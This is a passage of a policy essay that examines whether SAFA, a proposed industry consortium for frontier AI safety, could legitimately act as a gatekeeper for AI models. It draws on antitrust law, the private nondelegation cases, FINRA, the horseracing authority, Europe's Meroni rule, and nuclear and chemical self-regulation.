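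A 2004 statute already lets standards bodies that notify the government limit their liability to actual losses, provided they have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. It doesn't protect the companies that take part. To qualify, SAFA would have to admit members beyond its three founders, which would also make it a better gatekeeper.

An antitrust exemption that covered talks about dangerous capabilities would do much less damage than one that covered decisions about outsiders. In all three Supreme Court cases, a company whose product had been rejected brought an antitrust suit against the body that rejected it or a competitor that influenced the decision. If Congress ruled out such suits for AI, a newcomer like the one in the example might have no way to challenge SAFA's refusal.

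### Why developers of open models are worried

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are the easiest to exclude with a safety standard. Their developers can't watch what users do, so a standard requiring constant monitoring would exclude these models whatever their capabilities. The fear that SAFA will shut competitors out of writing its rules therefore concerns open-source developers above all, as 李 reports.

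Thirty-two technology companies and industry organisations had made a broader case for open models in July, in a statement about government restrictions rather than SAFA. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports their argument that open models strengthen competition and let outsiders find flaws, and that reliance on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Many of the signatories profit from open models, including Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run them. But OpenAI, one of SAFA's founders, also signed, so the founders aren't uniformly hostile to open models.

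The signatories conceded that open models carry "real and distinct risks". Nobody can recall an open model once it has been downloaded, so a strict standard may be right even if it suits the companies that sell closed models. SAFA could reduce the suspicion that it favors those companies by limiting the harm a model may enable rather than prescribing how its developer must prevent it. An open model would then pass if it remained harmless after skilled attackers had removed its safeguards, and a closed model would fail if attackers could easily trick it.

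### The defenders' replies

If one developer causes a disaster, the others' reputations suffer too. Nuclear and chemical companies have policed one another partly for this reason, and AI companies could do the same. This would give SAFA's members a real motive to stop one another's most dangerous releases. But it doesn't help the newcomer in the example, because the risk to their reputations gives members another reason to refuse its model, and they have no reason to approve it.

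Defenders can also point to FINRA, whose board has more public representatives than industry ones. SAFA could copy this rule without a statute. The Council on Foreign Relations article still raises a concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. For instance, a retired official might join the board with no ties to AI companies and later invest in one. Regular disclosure would reveal the investment, but someone outside the industry would still need the power to remove the official.

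The record at FINRA is also mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA didn't use its new power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" on any firm in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, so it isn't a neutral judge, and a slow start doesn't prove capture. Still, doubts about FINRA's independence persist even though its board has a public majority and the SEC supervises it.

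The most uncomfortable reply for SAFA's critics is that companies capture public regulators too. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, whose members were public officials, decided which airlines could fly between states. From 1950 to 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled domestic market and approved none, which protected the established airlines from new competitors.

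The US Civil Aeronautics Board protected the established airlines, which is a good reason not to assume that a public gatekeeper for AI would treat newcomers fairly. But a Senate investigation publicised this protection in 1975, and three years later Congress passed a law that phased out the board's control over routes and fares. The board closed at the end of 1984.

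## The missing statute

Congress could phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes because that control came from an act of Congress. SAFA as planned would have no founding law to amend or repeal. Its founders could write rules for it that copy much of what a statute normally contains.

### What a founding law settles

| What the law settles | How it works for a public body | What a consortium could use instead |
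| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Elected legislators choose it | The founders write one into the charter |
| Limits on power | The body may do only what the law allows | By-laws list its powers |
| Appointments | Elected officials choose the leaders, or decide who will | The founders choose the board, or decide who will |
| Funding | The law provides a budget or lets the body charge fees | Members sign a long-term funding contract |
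| Consultation and reasons | The body must publish proposals, take comments and explain itself | By-laws promise the same |
| Court review | People harmed by an unlawful decision can sue | By-laws offer arbitration |
| Repeal | A later legislature can change or abolish the body | Members can amend the by-laws or close it |

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, most US federal agencies that want to make a binding rule must normally publish a draft, let anyone comment and explain their final choice. The Act also lets a court strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means that the agency ignored something important or gave no sensible reason.

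These duties can also apply to a private body that works under a statute. In 2020 Congress gave the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit company, power over thoroughbred racing. The Authority based its fees partly on prize money. Churchill Downs, which runs racetracks, received a bill for about $2 million and sued. In April 2026 a federal court ruled that the formula was arbitrary and capricious, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), and the Authority now charges for each horse that starts a race. A small developer that thought SAFA's fees favoured its founders couldn't bring this kind of case and would have to find a breach of contract or of antitrust law.

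### What by-laws can copy

SAFA could copy most of the wording of a good statute. Its by-laws could state a public purpose, list its powers, allow time for comments and require written reasons for every refusal. They could even make it more open than some bodies backed by a statute. Ryan (2026) points out in *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* that FINRA, for example, is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and most other federal openness laws.

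But members can usually amend their by-laws. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main association of brokers merged its regulatory work with the New York Stock Exchange's. The association had to change its by-laws first, and 64 per cent of the members who voted agreed, according to López-Bermúdez in *Between Contract and Command*. Some of the others sued over the terms and lost. The SEC also had to approve the merger, whereas SAFA's founders would need only one another's approval to rewrite its rules.

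The founders could make amendments harder by requiring the consent of a university or a charity. That would protect SAFA against a sudden change of mind, though the founders would still choose that institution and decide which clauses needed its consent.

Enforcement is a separate problem, because by-laws work much like a contract, which outsiders normally can't enforce. Suppose SAFA promised written reasons for every refusal and then turned down a newcomer's model without giving any. As a non-member, the newcomer might have no claim. Contract law does let the founders name outsiders who may enforce a promise, and even make that right irrevocable. They could give it to every developer that applies for approval, but giving it to everyone a released model might harm would be much harder, and the founders would have little reason to try.

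A by-law cannot turn the founders' purpose into one that elected representatives chose, or give those representatives the power to repeal it. By-laws also bind only those who accept them, so a developer that never joined SAFA could ignore it without breaking any rule. To bind such a developer by law, the founders would need a legislature's help, and the US Constitution limits the help that Congress can give.

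### The two coal cases

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give coercive public power to private parties who aren't subordinate to a government body. The doctrine comes largely from two disputes about coal.

In 1935 Congress passed a law to rescue the coal industry, where mines were undercutting one another's prices and wages. It let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half the miners, and those hours then bound every other mine that had accepted the industry's code. Minimum wages were set in a similar way within each district. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). It called this delegation in its "most obnoxious form", because the power went to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of others in the same business. The owner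 of a large mine with modern machinery, for instance, might agree to wages that would ruin a small one.

Accepting the code was voluntary on paper, but a mine that refused paid a 15 per cent tax on its coal, while one that accepted got nine-tenths of the tax back. The Court did not consider this a real choice, writing that someone who acts to avoid a monetary penalty "does not agree; he yields to compulsion".

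Congress tried again in 1937. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission set the prices and had "authority and surveillance" over the producers, who "function subordinately" to it. Mines that stayed outside the scheme still faced a heavy tax, so the ruling meant Congress could compel mines to take part as long as a public body was in charge.

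The Supreme Court has applied the doctrine only sporadically since then, and scholars disagree about which part of the Constitution it rests on, according to the Harvard Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Grants Injunction in Constitutional Challenge to Private Regulator* (2024). In June 2025 the Court upheld, six to three, a private company's role in helping the Federal Communications Commission run a fund for telephone and internet subsidies, because the company only advised and the commission made the decisions.

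A consortium with legal power to block its competitors' models would look a lot like the coal producers under the 1935 coal act. If it could only recommend refusing a model and a federal agency made the decision, it would look more like the producers under the 1937 act.

### How FINRA works under the SEC

American brokers regulated themselves long before any statute required it. In 1792, a group of 24 agreed to trade with one another and to charge a commission of at least a quarter of a per cent. Their successors at the New York Stock Exchange fined or expelled members who broke the rules. López-Bermúdez explains that honest brokers had reason to support this, since investors who couldn't tell them from crooks would pay all brokers less. But the system also let established firms impose costs on smaller rivals.

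After the crash of 1929, Congress created the SEC to supervise the exchanges, and in 1938 it extended the model to brokers who traded elsewhere. William Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". But in 1975, after a series of scandals, Congress gave the SEC much more control.

FINRA is now a private company with a yearly budget of more than $1.3 billion, mainly from its members' fees. Nearly all brokers have had to join it or its predecessor since 1983, and it regulates more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 people. The government appoints none of its leaders. But most of its new rules need the SEC's approval before they take effect, and the SEC can change its existing rules or revoke its registration.

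The SEC's control over individual cases is looser. FINRA's investigators can demand documents and testimony without asking the SEC or a court, and FINRA usually bars people for life if they don't respond at all. If a firm contests a charge, the case goes to a panel of one FINRA employee and two industry volunteers. The firm can appeal to another FINRA body and then to the SEC, which looks at the case afresh and may cancel the penalty. After that, the firm can go to a federal appeals court.

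FINRA punishes several hundred firms and people in a typical year, but most cases end in settlements. Ryan, a former deputy head of enforcement at FINRA who now works for a group that sues regulators, counts no more than a handful of contested cases a year that reach the SEC, and concludes that the SEC plays no visible supervisory role in most cases. That is probably too strong, since a firm that could win an appeal can demand a better settlement. But a small firm that can't afford years of litigation has less bargaining power, however weak the case against it.

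Even a completed appeal may involve less checking than it seems to. In *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, Hammond (2016) found that federal agencies tend to defer to the private bodies they supervise, and that courts then defer to the agencies. If a private AI regulator were supervised this way, a developer could appeal its decision twice without anyone outside the industry assessing the developer's model afresh.

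López-Bermúdez defends much of FINRA's internal discipline by arguing that members agree to its rules when they apply to join. *Carter Coal* makes this argument difficult, because a broker who refuses to join loses far more than 15 per cent of its sales. López-Bermúdez accepts that the most severe penalties, such as expulsion, need full review by the SEC or a court.

### Alpine Securities

The broker Alpine Securities tested that point. FINRA had ordered it to stop breaking rules on fees and misusing customers' property. Alpine sued in 2023, arguing that FINRA was unconstitutional. FINRA then began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine for disobeying the order. The law blog Notice & Comment explains that Alpine could ask the SEC to review an expulsion, but the expulsion would take effect before the review.

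In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Alpine would probably win on this point, and barred FINRA from enforcing any expulsion of Alpine until the SEC had reviewed it, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). An expulsion that took effect before review could drive away a firm's customers and staff, and winning an appeal afterward would then do the firm little good.

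The ruling is narrow. The law firm Stradley notes that it came at a preliminary stage and covers only expulsions in fast-track proceedings. It also doesn't cast doubt on penalties the SEC has already upheld. Alpine sought a broader ruling from the Supreme Court, which declined to take the case in June 2025. According to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025), that left FINRA's structure intact and sent the dispute back to the district court.

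Legal challenges to FINRA have continued in other cases. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA's officials enforce federal law and so must be appointed as the Constitution prescribes for federal officers. On this view, FINRA is already unlawful and Congress couldn't create a similar body for AI. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument to a court, but the D.C. Circuit did not adopt it in Alpine's case.

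The *Alpine* rule would be awkward for AI releases. While the SEC reviews an expulsion, the broker stays in business, and FINRA can keep watching it. If a developer could release a model while an agency reviewed a private body's refusal, people might download copies that nobody could recall, even if the agency later upheld the refusal.

Congress could avoid this by banning the release of frontier models until a federal agency clears them, much as it does with new drugs. A private body could still test a model and recommend a refusal. The model would have to wait because the law required it, and the private body would have no power of its own to stop the release.

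### The horseracing cases

The Horseracing Authority works under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and courts have disagreed for four years about whether the FTC has enough control over it. At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the policy. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this arrangement put a private company above a government agency. About six weeks later Congress let the FTC change or cancel the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered this change have accepted it.

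The courts disagree about enforcement. In June 2026 Judge Duncan wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Authority could investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without the FTC's permission. In one case, private investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in his trailer. He received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. Duncan compared the Authority to a club of car enthusiasts that a city allows to stop and fine speeding drivers. Most people would say the club was enforcing the law, even if the police could cancel the fines later.

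The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same provisions in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC can write rules about how the Authority enforces the law, for example by requiring permission before a search. So the courts disagree about whether a power of control is enough if the agency hasn't used it. FINRA is safer than the Authority on the Fifth Circuit's stricter view, because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself and remove its directors.

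The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the Authority kept working in most of the country. By July the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the Authority planned to appeal the Fifth Circuit's decision, FBT Gibbons reported. If the Court agrees with the Fifth Circuit that after-the-fact review isn't enough, a private AI body probably couldn't fine a developer or demand its records without a federal agency's prior approval.

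The Fifth Circuit rejected two other objections, including the claim that the Authority's directors had to be appointed as federal officers. It reasoned that the government had neither created the company nor chosen its directors. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, took the opposite view on 3 December. A judge in the *Alpine* case had earlier noted the strange result of exempting private entities. Congress couldn't give major executive power to an official whom the President can neither appoint nor remove, but it could give the same power to a private employee whom the President can't appoint or remove either. If Berry and Morgan are right, an AI regulator with coercive powers would need leaders appointed like those of an ordinary agency, which would remove much of the reason for making it private.

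The other objection was that people in the racing business were regulating their own competitors. It failed because the challengers hadn't shown that the directors had a financial interest in doing so. Such an interest would be easier to show if Congress gave public power to a board on which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged a rival's model.

### Why a voluntary body can be lawful without having authority

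All these limits apply when a government hands over power. The government has given SAFA no such power, so the private nondelegation doctrine doesn't apply to it. Hammond likewise distinguishes purely voluntary schemes from private regulators that issue binding law under an agency's supervision. SAFA could publish standards, test its members' models and expel a member without asking Congress or the SEC.

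This would probably remain true even if SAFA became very powerful. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, the private body that runs much of American college sport, pressed a public university in Nevada to suspend its basketball coach. The coach argued that the university had no practical alternative to obeying, but in 1988 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the association was still a private actor. If cloud companies refused to host models that SAFA hadn't approved, a court might well reach the same conclusion about SAFA. The excluded developer would then have to rely mainly on antitrust law.

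But the absence of a legal ban doesn't give SAFA a right to be obeyed. Its members would have to do what they had promised by contract. Anyone else could reasonably object that three companies should not decide which models the public may use, and SAFA could not point to any public decision that had settled the matter.

If Congress made that decision, the constitutional limits would apply. A heavy federal tax on models that SAFA hadn't approved would leave developers with about as little choice as coal producers had under the 1935 coal code. SAFA would then need a public supervisor with real control over it.

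### Whether the states have already given anyone this power

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a release depend on a private body's approval.

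Illinois's SB 315 comes closer because it gives private auditors a compulsory role. Large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who finds serious faults could embarrass a developer or draw a regulator's attention, but a yearly audit doesn't determine whether a particular model may go on sale.

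SAFA might still gain some influence this way, since it plans to set qualifications for auditors. If Illinois accepted only auditors with those qualifications, a private standard would have legal force. Illinois could later withdraw its acceptance, which would give the public some control over SAFA that the founders' by-laws can't provide.

The founders can also point to encouragement from the politicians behind these laws. In September five state legislators urged the laboratories to set up a jointly negotiated framework for slowing AI development, with outside verification, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). But they added that this wouldn't replace government action. They were also speaking for themselves, and no legislature had voted to give the laboratories any power.

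### Cato's dilemma

If Congress gave a private AI regulator legal power, it would face a dilemma that the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, set out in 2026. A loosely supervised body would exercise public power without answering properly to the public, while a tightly supervised one would acquire the approvals, appeals and delays it was supposed to avoid. Cato thinks FINRA's history shows the second problem, because the SEC gradually took over so many decisions that self-regulation became something close to federal administration.

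FINRA's history supports only part of this. The SEC controls most of FINRA's rules, but Ryan's figures suggest that it rarely gets involved in individual cases. FINRA can therefore act fairly quickly against a firm, even though its rules need approval. It is also exempt from federal pay scales, which would matter a great deal to an AI regulator competing with AI labs for staff. A private body can therefore have advantages other than speed, and supervision needn't remove them.

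Supervision also delays releases less if it covers only the decisions that need it. Suppose a private body examines 20 frontier models a year and refuses two. A federal agency that spent 30 days reviewing each result would add 600 days of waiting in total, but only 60 if it reviewed just the refusals. The 18 approved models could be released as soon as the tests were finished. The agency would also need to check approvals, because nobody appeals against a decision that was too lenient, but it could check a sample.

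The dilemma is harder to escape when the supervisor lacks expertise. An agency that can't understand the private body's tests has to trust them or slowly develop its own. Some of SAFA's planners already doubted that CAISI, the government's testing office, could keep up. Congress would therefore have to build up some public expertise even if private testers did most of the testing. It also couldn't count on the supervisor being independent of politics, since the President can now dismiss the heads of most such agencies. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, raises the possibility that some of those agencies are now open to legal challenge themselves.

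Cato's remedy is to divide the work among several specialised private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all testers. The private bodies could write standards, run tests and give provisional approval. A federal agency would make any decision to block a release or punish a developer, or the decision would take effect only after a quick independent review. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews and decide in advance whether a developer could release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

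This is a sensible way to divide the powers, and it fits the coal cases well. Splitting the testing among several bodies is more doubtful. If three bodies each test a model for a different danger and each wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models, about 14 per cent of safe models will fail at least one test, assuming the errors are independent.

Competition between testers in the same field creates the opposite problem. Suppose each of three testers catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, and a developer needs approval from only one. If their errors are independent, all three will reject the same dangerous model only 51 per cent of the time, so a developer that can keep trying will get almost half of its dangerous models approved. Cato recognises that developers may shop around for a lenient tester, and relies on the common minimum standard to prevent it. Assigning each model to one tester,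 and keeping the result on record wherever the developer goes next, would help more.

Some dangers also don't clearly belong to any existing agency. Cato counts the loss of human control over AI among the real risks, but no agency has dealt with it before. CAISI would probably have to take it on, so at least one part of the system would still depend on a new and fairly small office.

### Europe's stricter limit

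The European rule also began with heavy industry. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, ran a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. It left much of the work to two private-law bodies, which calculated how much each steel company had to pay. An Italian company called Meroni challenged its bill, and in 1958 the Community's court ruled in its favour.

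The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court, but the two bodies in Brussels did not. The High Authority had therefore given them more power than it had itself. The court also held that the High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" under strict supervision. It couldn't delegate the wide discretion needed to make economic policy, because that would upset the treaty's balance between the institutions.

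European judges have since applied *Meroni* less strictly to public agencies. In 2014 they upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling, or betting that a price will fall, when financial stability is threatened. The legislation specified when the regulator could act, and courts could review what it did. The judges also pointed out that this regulator, unlike the two bodies in *Meroni*, was a public body created by the EU's legislature.

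American courts ask mainly whether a public agency can overrule the private body. *Meroni* also restricts how much judgement the delegated task may involve. Under the American rule, a private body could probably propose a broad standard for "safe" models if an agency could rewrite it. Under *Meroni*, EU institutions would have trouble delegating the choice of standard. They could more easily hire a private laboratory to measure whether a model raised volunteers' success at a set of biological tasks above a limit fixed by law. Like the American doctrine, *Meroni* restricts which powers public institutions may delegate, so it wouldn't stop three companies from setting up a voluntary body in Europe.

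## Whether a private gatekeeper could gain authority by other means

A company that decides not to sell its own product isn't governing anybody. SAFA's defenders can therefore argue that much of what it might do needs no delegated power. They can also argue that a flawed joint body would be better than leaving each laboratory to decide alone. The nuclear and chemical industries have both tried similar joint bodies, and their results were very different from each other.

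### Holding back your own model and blocking someone else's

Anthropic didn't need the public's permission to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It would be different if Anthropic and its rivals got the big cloud providers to turn away a newcomer's model. The newcomer wouldn't have agreed to this, and companies with no public authority would be stopping it from doing something the law allows.

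An agreement between competitors to delay their own models is harder to classify. Suppose three laboratories finish similar models in March and agree to wait until September. Users as a group would gain 4 units of benefit a month from having all three models. If only one laboratory waited, most users would switch to another model, so the group would lose only 0.5 units a month, or 3 over the six months. If all three wait, the group loses the full 4 units a month, or 24 in total. Each laboratory may have every right to wait, but together they remove the alternatives that normally protect customers from any one company's decision.

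The delay may still be a good idea. If it prevents expected harm of 40, the public gains 16 overall, but if it prevents only 10, the public loses 14. The laboratories can't settle which is true by pointing out that they own the models, because most of the gains and losses fall on other people.

Defenders can answer that nobody is entitled to a dangerous product. Two factories may agree to stop dumping poison in a river without asking the people downstream, since they had no right to dump it. This argument is convincing if the models would give any buyer working instructions for a biological weapon, but less so if the danger is uncertain and the models would also save lives. Somebody then has to weigh the danger against the benefits, and three companies that might save money by slowing down are badly placed to do that for everyone.

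A joint delay needs little public authority if it is short, responds to a specific danger and leaves other developers free to carry on. The laboratories could publish their evidence and let the delay end automatically unless they found new reasons to extend it. An industry-wide slowdown, which Hassabis's proposal allowed for, would be far too big to count as a private matter.

The government could approve a joint delay without creating a regulator. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests that the President could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial emergencies. The agreement would be exempt from antitrust liability. In 2020 federal officials used the same law to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. By sponsoring the agreement, an elected government would accept responsibility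 for it, though not for every decision the companies made under it.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard for imperfect institutions

The United States has no good public regulator for frontier models, although critics often compare SAFA with one. In late 2026 the realistic alternative to SAFA was for each laboratory to decide alone, with an occasional improvised order from Washington. Even a flawed joint decision could be better than three separate ones. In the earlier example, three laboratories deciding together ignored most of the harm to the public, but they still held back some dangerous models that each would have released if deciding alone.

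How good does such a body have to be before people should accept its decisions? Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, proposed an answer for bodies like the World Trade Organization (WTO), which make rules for people who never elected them. They define legitimacy as the right to rule. If an institution has it, people have some reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they would have preferred different ones. The standard is lower than justice, because people disagree so much about justice that they would otherwise support hardly any institution. An institution should meet these conditions:

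- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it, although a few may stay out.
- It doesn't persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that people couldn't get without it, and no feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of changing over.
- It follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it claims to have.
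- It gives outsiders the information they need to judge all this, and lets them challenge its goals and whom it answers to.

Buchanan and Keohane treat the conditions on injustice, benefits and integrity as matters of degree. An institution might fail one or two of them and still be legitimate if there were no feasible alternative, life without it were "sufficiently grim", and it had the means and will to correct the fault. SAFA's defenders could reasonably appeal to this exception.

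The best case for SAFA's authority rests on its benefits. As long as Congress does nothing, SAFA may well be the only body that can make three rivals wait for one another. But this argument depends on what else is feasible and weakens as soon as Congress is able to create something better, so it could justify SAFA in 2027 but not in 2032.

Defenders also have to weigh the new problems a joint body would create against its benefits. If three laboratories share one test and it misses a danger, all three may release models with the same fault. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. SAFA might also make Congress less likely to act, and its founders would then be partly responsible for the lack of alternatives.

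Consent is a harder condition for SAFA to meet. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak country's membership of the WTO is voluntary, since staying out would be so costly. A small developer that needed SAFA's approval to get cloud hosting would be in much the same position. Buchanan and Keohane also relax the usual democratic requirements only because there is no world electorate or parliament. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. The United States has both, even if Congress is slow to act.

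The excuse is better for the effects of American models abroad, since no elected body represents everyone they might harm. But foreign governments haven't consented to SAFA either, and the Council on Foreign Relations piece predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body judge international standards. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) argues that what makes an institution legitimate depends partly on which communities have to accept it. Engineers might accept SAFA because its tests were good, while a foreign government would probably also want a say in what it tested for.

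SAFA could meet the condition on information without waiting for others to act. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that hides its workings to a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect a used car, which gives buyers good reason to suspect the car. They also warn that an institution can be highly accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank answered closely to its biggest donors, but this did little for the people its rules affected. SAFA could report to its founders every week and still have the same fault. It would do better to publish its test results and its reasons for both approving and refusing models, and to give critics a regular chance to dispute the standard itself.

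### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards alongside stricter public regulation. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its board consists of senior industry executives, so it is formally about as independent as SAFA would be if the founders ran it.

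The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, when it was looking for a model for oil companies. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. In each team of about 20 people, a third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks observing work on site, including how operators handled simulated emergencies.

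INPO then graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president read the grades to the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. A 5 meant the plant would shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The utilities' jointly owned insurer also saw the grades, and charged more to cover plants that did badly. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had tried.

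INPO showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including operators asleep on the job, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't do enough about them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant shut. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

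Over the following decades American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and the oil spill commission gave INPO part of the credit. Joseph Rees had already judged it a success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). As the title suggests, utilities cared about one another's plants because one accident could turn the public against all of them. But INPO's effect is hard to isolate, because every utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the government tightened its own rules after the same accident.

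INPO does badly on openness. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and didn't publish its reports. NRC inspectors could read its evaluations at the plants but not take them away. Secrecy may have made utilities more candid, but it meant the public had to rely on the NRC.

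### Why Responsible Care achieved less

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. At the end of the 1980s, the chemical industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices, and made every member adopt it.

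The companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. The code on pollution called for continuing reductions without specifying their size, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it never did.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted the emissions by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than average to begin with, and they then improved no faster than the companies that stayed out. Some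 estimates showed members improving more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. The programme does seem to have reduced accidents, although estimates of how much differ more than fourfold. Companies had a stronger reason to take the accident codes seriously, because an accident can destroy a company's own plant, while much of the harm from its pollution falls on its neighbours.

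The table sets the two programmes beside the plans for SAFA.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | SAFA, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks the members | Permanent inspectors and staff from other utilities | Mostly the members themselves | Third parties, and possibly SAFA |
| What follows a bad result | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance and sometimes action by the NRC | Advice and gentle pressure | Not announced |
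| Public authority behind it | The NRC can shut a plant | No agency enforces the codes | No government oversight |
| Competition between members | Limited | Ordinary | Intense |

King and Lenox thought INPO probably worked because somebody could punish a utility that cheated, and cited Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King later compared a wider range of programmes and, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, found that the effective ones faced pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, and had impartial checks on whether members complied. We can't tell from two industries which difference mattered most, but SAFA has settled on only one of these features, outside testing, and whether that testing is impartial depends on who picks the testers.

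SAFA would have some of INPO's advantages. It has three founders, which makes it easier for each to watch the others, and a disaster at one could hurt them all. But nuclear utilities mostly served separate areas, so they could lend staff to a struggling neighbour without losing customers. An engineer on loan from OpenAI to inspect an Anthropic model would learn things that could help OpenAI compete. The oil spill commission had the same worry about oil companies, whose technology was also more varied and changed faster than that of nuclear plants.

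Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said it was too early to commit, or that INPO's methods might not suit small reactors. Membership is voluntary, so they can stay out, but they still need government permission to run a reactor.

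This limits what SAFA's founders can take from the nuclear example. A utility needs a licence from the NRC before it opens a plant, and INPO then inspects how well the utility runs it. INPO is therefore a good precedent for private inspectors who work alongside a public gatekeeper, but not for a private body that decides by itself whether a product is safe enough to release.

### Whether SAFA would delay a law or prepare one

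Legislators who see an industry regulating itself may turn to more urgent matters. American power companies opposed rules on toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency backed away from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The oil spill commission cited this as a warning, along with a voluntary programme from 2004 in which the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman abandoned the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

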